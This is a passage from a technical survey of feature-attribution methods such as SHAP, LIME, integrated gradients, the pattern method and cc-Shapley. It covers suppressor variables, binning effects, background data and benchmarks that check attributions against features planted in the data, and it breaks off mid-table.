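| Method | Input (0.5, 0.5) | Input (1, 1) | Input (2, 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
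| Interventional SHAP | (0.5, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Observational SHAP | (0.3, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.4) | (1.2, 0.8) |
| LIME, default | (0.44, 0) | (1.84, 0) | (1.84, 0) |
| LIME without bins | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

LIME agrees with interventional SHAP on the unused feature. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that this holds for any bounded model, apart from sampling noise.

Unlike SHAP's scores, LIME's do not add up to the prediction minus the average. Default LIME gives the same scores to every input in the same combination of bins, so doubling x₁ from 1 to 2 doesn't change its score, but raising it from 0.6 to 0.7 crosses a bin boundary and quadruples the score. Without bins, LIME reports this model's slope, which is the same everywhere.

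### When a used feature gets no score

Garreau and von Luxburg first studied a simplified LIME in *Explaining the Explainer* (2020). They assumed normally distributed training data and weighted samples by their actual distance from the input instead of counting bins. For a linear model, they proved that each LIME coefficient is proportional to the model's partial derivative with respect to that feature, so features with zero derivative get a score of zero.

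However, the constant of proportionality differs between features. One experiment used the model f = 10x₁ − 10x₂, which ignored eight other features. At a kernel width of 1, LIME gave x₁ a score of about 11.4 and x₂ about −4.1, although the output is equally sensitive to both. At a width of 0.53, x₂'s score was zero but x₁'s was not.

This happens because the weighted samples centre on a point between the training mean and the input, and the kernel width determines where. If that point is the midpoint of the input's bin, samples inside and outside the bin have the same average, so the linear fit gives the feature a score of zero. For f = x₁ and x₁ = 0.5, whose bin runs from 0 to 0.67, this occurs at a kernel width of about 0.70.

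The default software counts bins instead, and with those weights Garreau and von Luxburg found that the kernel width has no effect on the scores of a linear model. The number of bins can still reduce a feature's score to zero. With x₁ = 0.1, default LIME, which uses four bins, gives x₁ a score of 0.44. With five bins, x₁ lies in the central one, whose average equals that of the other four, so its score is zero. The score would still be zero if the model were f = 100x₁. In Garreau and von Luxburg's experiment with ten features, changing from four bins to five moved all ten scores close to zero.

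For nonlinear models, the kernel width matters again. When they varied it for a model of wine quality, one feature's score changed sign. They recommend a large width partly to avoid this, but a large width can hide features that matter only in combination. In the first section's product example, f = x₁x₂, each feature is +1 or −1 and the input is (1, 1). Default LIME gives each feature 0.44, close to the Shapley value of 0.5. As the width grows, the sample weights become equal and both scores fall to zero, because neither feature predicts the output on its own. As the width shrinks, both scores approach 2, which is how much the output changes when one feature flips.

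### Text and images

For text and images, LIME only removes words or patches from the input, so it does not need a summary of the training data. The training data therefore affect its scores mainly through the model.

*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) studies linear models whose inputs are TF-IDF values, which are high for words that are frequent in a document but rare in the collection. With default settings, LIME gives each word a score of about 1.36 times the product of its coefficient in the model and its TF-IDF value. The collection therefore affects the score through the model's inputs.

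*What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows that if the model is smooth, LIME's score for an image patch resembles the sum of the integrated gradients of the patch's pixels. The two methods can therefore give similar maps, even though only integrated gradients uses the network's internal structure.

### What happens when ages become age groups

Analysts often group the values in a numerical column before they train or explain a model. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) tested how this affects Kernel SHAP and LIME. Patel trained a random forest on 12 columns of US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then left the model unchanged.

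Patel replaced each age with the midpoint of its bin before passing it to the model, using three, five or ten bins of either equal width or equal numbers of people. Each time, Patel used both methods to explain the same 120 held-out predictions, running SHAP with three random seeds and LIME with five. Patel switched off LIME's own binning because it would have grouped the ages even in the comparison runs.

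Patel measured the noise from random sampling by explaining the original inputs with different seeds. The median change in the score for age was 0.00036 for SHAP and 0.00226 for LIME. The second and third columns of the table show the median change caused by binning, divided by this noise. The last column gives the number of people whose predicted class stayed the same but whose SHAP score for age changed by more than the 95th percentile of the changes between seeds.

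| Bins for age | SHAP change relative to noise | LIME change relative to noise | Predicted class changed | Class unchanged, large SHAP change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3, equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 | 5.8% | 94% |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 | 1.7% | 73% |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 | 0.8% | 52% |
| 3, equal numbers | 17.0 | 1.15 | 1.7% | 90% |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 0.99 | 3.3% | 85% |
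| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.10 | 0.8% | 45% |

Binning the ages hardly changed the forest's accuracy. Its area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking of people by income class, was 0.914 with the original ages and at least 0.909 with binned ages, so someone who checked only the predictions would have concluded that binning was harmless.

"Large" in the last column means large relative to a very small amount of noise. With ten equal-frequency bins, the median SHAP change was 0.0009, less than a tenth of a percentage point of predicted probability. With three equal-width bins, it was about two percentage points, which could matter to someone comparing the contributions of age and occupation.

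Binning barely changed the feature rankings. For both methods, the median rank correlation between the original and binned explanations was at least 0.979, and the median overlap among the top three features was complete. For LIME, a new seed changed the ranking more than binning did, with a median correlation of 0.944 between repeats. Patel compared binned and original explanations at the same seed, so LIME's low ratios mean that binning had less effect than a new seed, though it may still have had some.

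The SHAP scores changed because binning changed both the input and the background data. Three bins of equal width set every age under 41.3 to 29.2, and three bins with equal numbers of people set an age of 45 to 67. Patel proves that Kernel SHAP gives exactly the same scores for the model with binning built in as for the original model when the ages in both the input and the background rows are binned.

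This equivalence does not hold for LIME, which still drew unbinned ages and fitted a straight line through the resulting steps. Patel suggests this smoothing may explain LIME's smaller response. Another possible reason is that any change in the prediction relative to the average must appear in some SHAP score, whereas LIME's intercept can absorb it. LIME's noise could also have hidden a real effect. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and because it covers only one column and one random forest, it does not show how large the effect would be for a neural network.

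LIME's own measure of fit is the share of local variation that its linear model explains. The median share stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 even with the coarsest bins, so it did not indicate a problem.

### Scores that depend on distant data

SHAP compares a prediction with the model's average output over a set of rows called the background, usually a sample of the training data. Changing the background changes the scores even when the model and the input stay the same. For the model f = x₁ at x₁ = 1, interventional SHAP gives x₁ a score of 1 if its background average is 0, and −2 if that average is 3.

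The scores can also change because the model behaves differently on rows far from the one being explained. *VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) simulated three groups of patients with two measurements each. In the first dataset, the outcome was x₁ + 0.2x₂ for everyone. In the second, groups A and B kept this rule, but group C followed a different one in which the two measurements interacted. The study trained a neural network on each dataset and explained each network's prediction for a patient at (0, 0), the centre of group A.

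The two networks behaved almost identically near that patient. SHAP gave both features positive scores for the first network, but for the second it gave x₁ a higher score and x₂ a negative one. LIME's scores were more consistent. The pattern was much the same when the exact formulas, which are identical around (0, 0), replaced the trained networks, so small differences in training do not explain it.

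LIME's default settings do not guarantee this stability. Suppose a table has one column, with half its values spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the other half between 9 and 11. One model outputs x everywhere, and another outputs x up to 5 and −x above that. For the input 0.5, SHAP gives −4.5 for the first model and 5.5 for the second. Default LIME gives about −6 and 7, because it divides the values into four bins and compares the input's bin with the other three, two of which contain the distant values. To make LIME depend only on the model's behaviour near the input, a user has to switch off the binning and choose a narrow kernel.

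Gajewski and colleagues call SHAP's dependence on distant data an inherent flaw. Their alternative, VARSHAP, keeps the Shapley formula but changes the value function. It perturbs the unknown features slightly around the input and measures the variance of the output, so a feature scores highly if fixing its value removes much of that variance. For f = x₁ and perturbations with a variance of 0.25, the size of the score is 0.25 for x₁ and zero for x₂ at every input. The model f = −x₁ gets the same scores, so VARSHAP does not show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction.

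In a second simulation, the outcome was |x₁ + x₂|, and LIME assigned a substantial share of the attribution to an unused third feature at a point near x₁ + x₂ = 0, where the function has a kink. Gajewski and colleagues explain this by LIME's assumption that the model is locally linear. But Garreau and von Luxburg's proof also covers nonlinear models, so sampling noise, or settings outside the proof, seems a likelier cause.

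Whether SHAP's behaviour in the first simulation is a fault depends on what the reader wants to know. A doctor who asks why a patient's predicted risk is above the hospital average needs a comparison with the other patients, and the answer should change if the model's predictions for those patients change. A doctor who asks how the prediction would change if a measurement were slightly higher needs the local slope, which can have the opposite sign to the SHAP score.

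Analysts can also choose the background deliberately. A rejected loan applicant may learn more from being compared with accepted applicants than with everybody. If the model is f = x₁ and the applicant has x₁ = 1, the score for x₁ is −1 against accepted applicants, who average 2, but +1 against a general average of 0. The same value counts against the applicant in one explanation and in their favour in the other, so the score is hard to interpret unless the reader knows the comparison group.

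## Why do attributions mark features that carry no information about the label?

A feature can be independent of the label and still get one of the largest attribution scores. This happens with suppressors, which help a model by cancelling noise in another feature, as age did for blood pressure in the first section.

Suppose one instrument measures x₁ = z + d, where z is the label and d is noise, and a second records only the noise, so x₂ = d. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers z exactly and relies equally on both features, as in the first section's numerical example. It is the only linear model that fits the data perfectly, whereas duplicated features allow many.

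*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example. A disease is equally common in women and men, but it changes a physiological marker whose normal level differs between the sexes. A model that subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex makes better diagnoses. A clinician who sees a high score for sex might wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of the disease.

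### The best model when the noise is only partly shared

Two features rarely contain exactly the same noise. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, therefore study a model in which the noise is only correlated. The label z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the features are

x₁ = z + η₁ and x₂ = η₂,

where η₁ and η₂ are normal with mean 0, standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and correlation c.

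The best classifier uses x₂ to predict the noise in x₁. For a given x₂, the average of η₁ is (cs₁/s₂)x₂, so the classifier subtracts this amount from x₁ and takes the sign of the result. If the weights are scaled so that their squares sum to 1, they are

w₁ = α and w₂ = −αcs₁/s₂, with α = 1/√(1 + (cs₁/s₂)²).

For noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, cs₁/s₂ is about 1.01 and the weights are 0.70 and −0.71. The uninformative feature, x₂, has the slightly larger weight in absolute value. The best classifier that uses only x₁ is right 86.8 percent of the time, and adding x₂ raises this to 96.9 percent.

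Wilming and colleagues also describe a setting in which the weights are 0.44 for x₁ and 0.90 for the suppressor x₂, and they conclude that looking only at the top-ranked features would not solve the problem. That ranking depends on the units, however. If both features are measured in standard deviations, the suppressor's weight is always smaller in magnitude than that of x₁ in this model, because the two are in the ratio |c|s₁ to √(1 + s₁²). In the first setting, for example, the weights become 0.94 for x₁ and −0.50 for x₂. But even in that setting, x₂ gets a larger interventional SHAP score than x₁ for about a quarter of inputs.

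### What each method gives the suppressor

The table shows the scores that several methods produce for the classifier with weights 0.70 and −0.71. For methods whose scores depend on the input, we use the input (2, 1), which gives an output of 0.69.

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| LIME without bins | 0.94 | −0.50 |
| Interventional SHAP | 1.41 | −0.71 |
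| Integrated gradients, baseline of zero | 1.41 | −0.71 |
| Observational SHAP | 0.82 | −0.13 |
| Permutation importance (rise in squared error) | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| Pattern method | 0.91 | 0 |

The first four rows follow from the weights, as earlier sections showed for linear models. LIME's scores are in units of standard deviations, and interventional SHAP agrees with integrated gradients because both features average zero, the same as the baseline. (The formula that Wilming and colleagues print for integrated gradients contains squared inputs, which does not fit a linear model.)

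Counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change to an input that would flip the prediction, also change the suppressor, x₂. For the input (2, 1), the nearest point on the decision boundary is about (1.51, 1.49). Someone who read this as advice would try to raise x₂, which has no effect on the label.

Permutation importance is the shuffling test from the first section. Shuffling x₂ lowers the classifier's accuracy from 96.9 to 80.9 percent, below the 86.8 percent a classifier can reach without x₂, because the classifier still subtracts the shuffled x₂ and so adds unrelated noise to x₁ instead of removing noise from it.

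Because observational SHAP preserves the correlation between the features, one might expect it to give the suppressor nothing. Its value function gives these outputs for the input (2, 1):

- With only x₂ = 1 known, the expected output is 0. A high x₂ raises the expected value of x₁ by 1.01, and the classifier subtracts exactly this amount.
- With only x₁ = 2 known, the expected output is 0.95. A value this high suggests that the noise is positive, so the expected value of x₂ is 0.64.
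- With both known, the output is 0.69.

The score of x₂ is therefore ½(0 − 0) + ½(0.69 − 0.95) = −0.13. All of it comes from the order in which x₁ is known first, because x₂ then helps separate the signal from the noise, even though it carries no information about the label by itself.

### Why the pattern method gives zero

Haufe and a different group of co-authors proposed the pattern method for linear models in 2014. It scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. For x₂, this is

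w₁cs₁s₂ + w₂s₂² = αcs₁s₂ − αcs₁s₂ = 0.

The first term is the noise that reaches the output through x₁, and the second is the noise that the classifier subtracts. The two terms cancel because the classifier is optimal. For x₁, the covariance is α(1 + s₁²(1 − c²)), or 0.91. Wilming and colleagues' printed formula leaves out the 1, which is the variance of the signal.

Other measures give zero for x₂ for the same reason. A marginal plot shows the model's average output at each value of a feature, and the feature importance ranking measure (FIRM) is the standard deviation of that average across the feature's values. Here the average output is 0 for every value of x₂, so the plot is flat and FIRM is 0.

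The pattern method gives the suppressor x₂ a score of zero only if the model uses x₂ to cancel the noise perfectly. The classifier f = x₁ ignores x₂, but its output still contains the noise that it shares with x₂, so the method gives x₂ a score of 0.51. A pattern score therefore describes what the output correlates with and does not show that the model relies on a feature.

Another possible remedy is to change the inputs before training. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) tests this with whitening, which transforms the features so that they are uncorrelated. In the numerical example, the outcome depends on the transformation. If x₂ keeps its meaning and the new x₁ is the part of x₁ that x₂ does not predict, the classifier needs only the new x₁. A symmetric transformation changes both features, and the weights become 0.74 and −0.29. The new x₂ then contains some of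 the old x₁, so it now carries information about the label. In both cases the scores apply to mixtures of the original measurements.

### Suppressors in images

Wilming, Budding and colleagues tested more methods on 8-by-8-pixel images. They added a signal, which depended on the label, to the upper left and lower left corners. They added a distractor, which varied independently of the label, to the upper left and upper right corners. The upper right corner therefore carries no information about the label, but a classifier can use it to remove the distractor from the upper left.

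They made 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers, which became almost perfectly accurate at the highest strength. They graded the attributions by AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen informative pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen uninformative one, so chance is 0.5. LIME and two permutation measures levelled off at about 0.6, while SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did moderately well. FIRM, the pattern method and its two versions for neural networks, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, approached 1. LRP and the permutation measures even scored the upper right corner higher than the lower left, where the signal was free of the distractor.

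The pattern method had an advantage because the answer key marked the pixels where the researchers had added the signal, and the method estimates that signal from each pixel's covariance with the output. Its two neural-network versions also produced nearly the same map for a single image as for the whole dataset, and the map barely resembled the image. The researchers suggest that the statistics of the training data dominated these maps. That would be a serious drawback for anyone who wants to know why a network classified a particular image as it did.

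#### Shapes on noisy backgrounds

In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) extended the test to nonlinear problems. They generated 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels for each dataset, with T-shaped and L-shaped blocks on a noisy background, and compared sixteen attribution methods on up to three kinds of classifier. In one task, the shapes stayed in fixed positions and the classifier had to tell a T from an L. In another, the shapes could appear anywhere and in any of four rotations. In the XOR task, every image contained both shapes, and the label depended on whether they were both brighter or both darker than the background, or one was brighter and the other darker.

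Some backgrounds had independent noise in each pixel, and others were smoothed so that neighbouring pixels had similar values. Smoothing creates suppressors because a pixel just outside a shape then contains nearly the same noise as a pixel under it. A network can use the outside pixel to remove noise from the inside one.

In most cases, attributions were worse with smoothed backgrounds, as Clark and colleagues had predicted. No method was consistently best. With smoothed backgrounds, an edge-detection filter that doesn't use the network did better than nearly all sixteen methods on the XOR task and the task with moving shapes. The networks were at least 99.5 percent accurate on both tasks.

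The comparison between backgrounds is slightly confounded because the researchers set the strength of the shapes separately for each one. In the task with moving shapes, the shape had a weight of 0.575 when mixed with independent noise but only 0.375 with smoothed noise. The weaker shapes could also have made the attributions worse. The XOR task doesn't have this problem, since the weight was 0.1 for both backgrounds.

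Clark and colleagues suggest that parts of a photograph's background can act as suppressors because they can reveal the lighting, which a network can use to correct the brightness of an object. *Feature salience* points out that even a watermark can be a suppressor if it overlaps the object and a network uses it to remove the overlap.

### Extending the pattern method to nonlinear networks

A single covariance for the whole dataset cannot explain a network that uses different features for different inputs. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, introduced PatternLocal, which calculates the covariance near one input:

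1. Approximate the network around the input with a linear model, using LIME, Kernel SHAP or the gradient.
2. Take real examples from the training data and give more weight to those that are close to the input.
3. Calculate the linear model's output for each example.
4. Score each feature by its weighted covariance with that output, divided by the output's variance plus a small constant for stability.

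The PatternLocal paper illustrates the method with two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, and a noise term d. The features are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the label is the sign of s₁s₂. The best classifier takes the sign of (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). It uses x₃ only to cancel the noise, so x₃ is a suppressor. The gradient of this product, (w₁, w₂, w₃), always satisfies w₁ − w₂ + w₃ = 0. In a linear model with these weights, the covariance of x₃ with the output is the variance of d times the same sum, so it is also zero. PatternLocal therefore gives x₃ a score of zero, whereas LIME, Kernel SHAP and the gradient give it substantial credit.

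This proof uses the covariances of the whole dataset, so it holds exactly only when the neighbourhood in step 2 is very wide. In a very narrow neighbourhood with a round Gaussian kernel, the weighted features become almost uncorrelated and have nearly equal variances. PatternLocal then returns a multiple of the original linear weights, including the weight of the suppressor. Narrowing the neighbourhood therefore makes the explanation more local but removes suppressors less effectively.

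On Clark and colleagues' images, PatternLocal did better than the other methods in the XOR task and with moving shapes on independent noise. With moving shapes on smoothed noise, the edge filters did as well or better. In another XOR experiment, Gjølbye and colleagues kept the strength of the shapes constant and gradually replaced independent noise with smoothed noise. PatternLocal remained stable while every other method got worse, so correlated background noise is enough to cause the decline that Clark and colleagues reported.

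These results may make PatternLocal look better than it is. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned each method's settings by comparing its maps with the correct answers on a validation set, and those answers are available only in a benchmark. PatternLocal also had four settings to tune, while LIME had one.

They also used healthy adults' brain scans, to which other researchers had added artificial lesions. A network classified the lesions as regular or irregular in shape with more than 90 percent accuracy. The table shows two measures, and lower is better for both. Distance is how far the attribution would have to move to match the lesions, as a fraction of the largest distance in the image. The other measure is the share of the attribution that falls outside the lesions. For the last two columns, the researchers kept only attribution scores above 0.9, out of a maximum of 1.

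| Method | Distance | Outside lesions | Distance, top scores | Outside lesions, top scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 97% | 0.102 | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 97% | 0.196 | 98% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 89% | 0.166 | 54% |

With all scores included, PatternLocal was hardly better than LIME and worse than integrated gradients. Its top scores were closer to the lesions than any other method's, but most of the attribution in those scores still fell outside the lesions. PatternLocal scored patches of similar pixels instead of single pixels, which limits how precisely it can outline a lesion.

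### Is a score for a suppressor a mistake?

Haufe and colleagues think attribution methods should not mark features that carry no information about the label, at least for the purposes people usually have in mind. They propose the statistical association property, which requires any feature that a method marks as important to be statistically associated with the label. They call this a necessary condition for using attributions to diagnose models, make scientific discoveries or choose what to change in the world.

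A hiring model that gives weight to a protected attribute such as sex illustrates their reasoning. The model might use sex as a sign of how well someone will perform. It might also subtract the effect of sex from a biased test score, which would make its output less dependent on sex. An auditor would judge these two cases very differently, but the model's weights could be the same in both, so a method that receives only the model cannot distinguish them.

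The opposing view is that x₂ should get a nonzero score because the model uses it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan made this view an axiom, called sensitivity, when they introduced integrated gradients. If an input and a baseline differ in only one feature and the model gives them different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score. The classifier outputs 0.69 for the input (2, 1) and 1.41 for the baseline (2, 0), which differ only in x₂. Sensitivity therefore requires a nonzero score for x₂, while the association property requires zero. No method can satisfy both for this model, so improving the algorithms cannot settle the dispute.

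An engineer who maintains the instrument behind x₂ has good reason to prefer sensitivity. If the instrument fails and returns random readings, accuracy drops by 16 percentage points, and a score of zero would give the engineer no warning. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer may want to know which features a model uses, for instance to remove the unused ones. But a score that correctly describes the model would mislead a scientist looking for markers of a disease, who would waste effort on x₂.

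Wilming, Budding and colleagues reply that even describing the model requires the data. Since x₁ and x₂ are correlated, nobody can change one independently of the other in normal use, so tests that do this reveal little about how the model behaves there. They also worry that a doctor who knows that a highly scored feature has nothing to do with the disease may distrust a good model. Both points are reasons to publish the correlations along with the scores, but they don't show that the model does not use x₂.

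#### Features that matter only together

The association property also has a problem, because it can forbid a method from marking features that determine the label. Suppose x₁ is −1 or +1, x₂ is 0 or 1, the two are independent, and each takes its two values with equal probability. Let the label be x₁(x₂ − ½). As in the first section's product example, the two features together determine the label completely, but neither alone is associated with it, so the property would forbid a method from marking either one.

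Such examples depend on how the features are coded. If x₁ were 0 or 1, the label would average ¼ with the switch on and −¼ with it off, so x₂ alone would be informative. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, make the same general point with the product of two independent features that are 0 or 1, but their example does not work as printed, because knowing that one feature is 1 raises the probability that the product is 1 from ¼ to ½. The argument holds if the features take the values −1 and +1 instead.

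The XOR images show the same difficulty. Every pixel of the T is as likely to be bright as dark in both classes, so no single pixel is associated with the label. Clark and colleagues still count these pixels as important. Their definition allows this because it also accepts features linked to the label "by construction". The choice is sensible, but it goes beyond the association property as Haufe and colleagues state it.

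In the earlier benchmark paper, Wilming and colleagues suggest keeping only the features selected by both an attribution method and a statistical test of association. This would remove the suppressor from the first example, but it would also discard both features in the switch example. A looser test that accepts features associated with the label once other features are known would keep the switch. But it would also keep the suppressor, because only their causal role separates the two, as the first section explained.

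### Using causes to remove the suppressor

Martin and Haufe use causal knowledge to make this distinction. In their example, a doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. Glucose follows the equation

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U,

where C is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast and Y is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for the others. C has an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 25, 15 percent of patients have diabetes, and U is random noise with a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast has no effect on diabetes, but it helps to interpret the glucose reading.

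A patient with a glucose level of 140 has a 61 percent probability of diabetes if their breakfast is unknown. If they are known to have eaten a large breakfast (C = 100), the probability is 2 percent, because the breakfast explains the high reading.

Martin and Haufe apply the Shapley formula to the expected label given the known features, which for a perfect model is the same as observational SHAP. For this patient, glucose gets 0.17 and breakfast gets −0.30. These add up to −0.13, which is the patient's 2 percent minus the average of 15 percent. A reader could take breakfast's negative score to mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

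Their alternative, causal context Shapley or cc-Shapley, treats the feature being scored and the other known features differently. The feature being scored is simply observed, but the others are set by an outside intervention. For breakfast, the calculation goes as follows:

- When nothing else is known, learning about the breakfast leaves the probability of diabetes at 15 percent, so the contribution is zero.
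- When glucose is the known feature, the method treats it as if someone had set it to 140 directly. A glucose level set in this way no longer depends on diabetes or breakfast, so learning about the breakfast again leaves the probability at 15 percent.

Breakfast therefore gets zero. Glucose keeps its score of 0.17, and breakfast still affects that score as context, because setting someone's breakfast changes what a glucose reading means. In the product example, both features cause the label, so setting one has the same effect as observing it, and each keeps its Shapley value of ½ for the input (1, 1). The method gives the suppressor no credit but still credits features that matter only in combination.

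Unlike ordinary Shapley values, cc-Shapley scores do not add up to the prediction. For this patient they sum to 0.17, although the probability of diabetes is 13 percentage points below average, so someone who saw only these scores would think the patient had a raised risk. Martin and Haufe acknowledge this and argue that the unequal treatment of features is necessary, but it is a considerable drawback when explaining one person's result.

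The method also describes the label, not a trained network. Martin and Haufe chose this to show which features are relevant in the process that generated the data. They report that the causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues, which use the model's output, still give breakfast a negative influence. This is correct for the model, because its output falls when the input value for breakfast rises.

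In a second simulation, conventional Shapley values made a high body mass index appear to lower the risk of diabetes, even though it raised the risk in the simulated data. Cc-Shapley restored the expected direction. The researchers also predicted the level of one protein in human cells from the levels of others. The protein PKC had a slight positive association with the target, but its conventional Shapley values were mixed or negative. Its cc-Shapley values were slightly positive, in line with the association. This agreement is only indirect support for cc-Shapley, because the protein data come with a published causal graph but no correct attribution scores.

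To use cc-Shapley, an analyst must know the causal graph and assume that no hidden factor influences several of the variables. The analyst can then estimate the functions along the graph's arrows from data. In tests on 3,000 random linear systems, Martin and Haufe recovered the graph with an algorithm that requires linear relations and noise that is not normally distributed. The method also requires two fitted models per feature for every set of other features, so the amount of computation grows very quickly. It is also hard to apply to images, because a causal graph needs variables with a fixed meaning, and the same pixel can belong to an animal in one photograph and to the sky in the next.

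## How can an attribution be checked against what a network really uses?

The image benchmarks in the previous section scored attributions by where the researchers had put the signal. The location of that signal is a fact about the data, but the network may have learned to use a different signal that predicts the label equally well.

A benchmark by Adebayo and colleagues placed dogs and birds on backgrounds that matched the label perfectly, and its designers expected a correct attribution to mark only the background. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), Zhou, Booth and colleagues later trained a network on the same data and found that it was highly accurate when shown only the background, only the animal, or both. An attribution that marked the animal could therefore have been correct.

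In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) generated images in which objects in the centre and at the edge were both supposed to matter. But a network reached 100 percent training accuracy using only the objects at the edge.

If someone already suspects that a network uses a certain feature, they can change that feature and see whether the output changes. But people often use attributions to find features that nobody suspects, such as an unnoticed watermark. Researchers therefore test attribution methods in settings where they already know what the network uses.

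### Labels that only a planted feature can predict

Zhou and colleagues make every other clue useless. For a problem with two classes, they proceed as follows:

1. Keep each image's original label with probability r and flip it otherwise. With r = 0.5, the new label is a coin toss, so nothing in the original image predicts it.
2. Plant a feature that depends on the new label, such as a watermark in every positive image.
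3. Train a network and test it on new images. Without the planted feature, its expected accuracy cannot exceed r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. Higher accuracy shows that the network relies on the planted feature.

With r = 0.5 and 200 test images, the probability of getting 95 percent right by luck is below 10⁻⁴⁰.

They then measure the share of the total absolute attribution that falls inside the region that planting can alter. This region has to cover the changes for both classes, because a network can also use the absence of a feature. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, the network can identify a negative image just from the missing watermark at the top.

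Zhou and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-34 networks on photographs of similar bird species, each with one of five planted features: a watermark, a blurred border, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colour or a stripe of noise. About 70 of the networks exceeded 95 percent accuracy. For these, the share of attribution inside the altered region should have been close to 100 percent, but none of the five attribution methods achieved this consistently. A gradient-based version of SHAP did best, with an average of 69 percent in regions that covered 40 percent of the image, so an average pixel inside the region got about three times as much attribution as one outside. Plain gradients, LIME and two other methods did worse, and the results of all five methods varied with the kind of feature planted.

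The methods also tended to detect a watermark's presence better than its absence. During training, the share of attribution SHAP gave to watermarks rose with the network's accuracy, as it should, but most other combinations of method and planted feature showed only a weak or noisy trend. SHAP also detected large watermarks better than small ones, although people most need help finding inconspicuous features.

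A target of 100 percent may be too strict for some of these features. Pixels outside the region can act as suppressors, although Zhou and colleagues argue that they cannot contribute to the high accuracy. For example, a network can tell whether the centre of a photograph has been darkened by comparing its brightness with that of the surroundings. Watermarks avoid most of this difficulty because the text is recognisable by itself.

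Zhou and colleagues also applied the method to text. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. A network with an attention mechanism, which gives each word a weight when it combines the words into a prediction, was over 97 percent accurate, so it clearly used the articles. But over 11 training runs, the articles got an average of only 10.3 percent of the attention, slightly more than their 7.9 percent share of the words. One reason may be that an earlier layer mixes information between words, so a high attention weight on "beer" can pass on information about the article before it.

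### Networks with weights set by hand

Label reassignment shows that a network relies on a region, but not how much it relies on each pixel. Zhang and colleagues know how much their network relies on each pixel because they set its weights by hand instead of training it. The network counts the pixels of several chosen colours and outputs the most common colour.

The network detects colours with ordinary ReLU units. For a whole number x, the expression

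ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the result for "greater than 5" from the result for "greater than 4" gives a unit that responds only to 5. Three such units, for the red, green and blue values of a pixel, identify an exact colour. Later layers add up the detections. One version has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters, and every pixel in a coloured patch affects the count equally.

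Zhang and colleagues graded attributions by F₁ score, which combines the share of attribution that falls on relevant pixels with the share of those pixels' importance that the method recovers. A method passed if it scored at least 0.5.

- DeepSHAP passed when they ignored the signs of the scores. It failed when they graded positive and negative contributions separately, because it gave both signs to neighbouring pixels of the same colour.
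- LIME's result depended on the algorithm that divided the image into patches. It failed with one common algorithm and passed with two others.
- Integrated gradients passed when the baseline was the images' true background colour, a dark grey, and failed when it was black. Occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records the change in output, showed the same pattern.

Integrated gradients cannot give credit to pixels that match the baseline, so background pixels get none when the baseline is the true background. They can receive credit with a black baseline if the network responds to the change from black to grey.

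The answer key depends on a similar choice. It counts background pixels as irrelevant, even though painting one red would raise the count of red pixels. The key is correct for testing what happens when patches are replaced with background, but testing other changes would need a different key.

AttributionLab also tests a popular shortcut for grading attributions, in which pixels are inserted or deleted in order of their scores to measure how fast the output changes. The altered images are often off-distribution, and trained networks behave unpredictably on them. To imitate this behaviour, Zhang and colleagues added randomly connected channels that respond only to colours outside the dataset. The table gives the rank correlations between each measure's ranking of the attribution methods and the ranking by the known answer. Sensitivity-N is another measure based on altering pixels.

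| Measure | Network predictable on unseen colours | Network unpredictable on unseen colours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

With an unpredictable network, a researcher who chose a method by its insertion score would have done no better than by picking at random.

A method that fails in AttributionLab cannot be relied on for every network of this type. Passing is much weaker evidence, because AttributionLab's detectors stop responding when a colour value is off by a single step on a scale of 256, and trained networks are unlikely to have detectors that sharp.

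### Pixels that have no connection to the network

The weights of a trained network sometimes show a few facts about what it relies on. Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026), in *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, trained small spiking networks, whose units exchange all-or-nothing pulses, to recognise handwritten digits. The weights could take only two or three values, including zero. If a pixel has zero weight to every unit in the hidden layer, it cannot affect the output.

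Kar and colleagues counted a pixel as relevant if the size of its SHAP score exceeded a threshold. On average, 47 percent of these pixels had no connection to the hidden layer. This share fell as they used more samples to estimate the SHAP scores.

| Samples | Relevant pixels with no connection | Computing time |
| --- | --- | --- |
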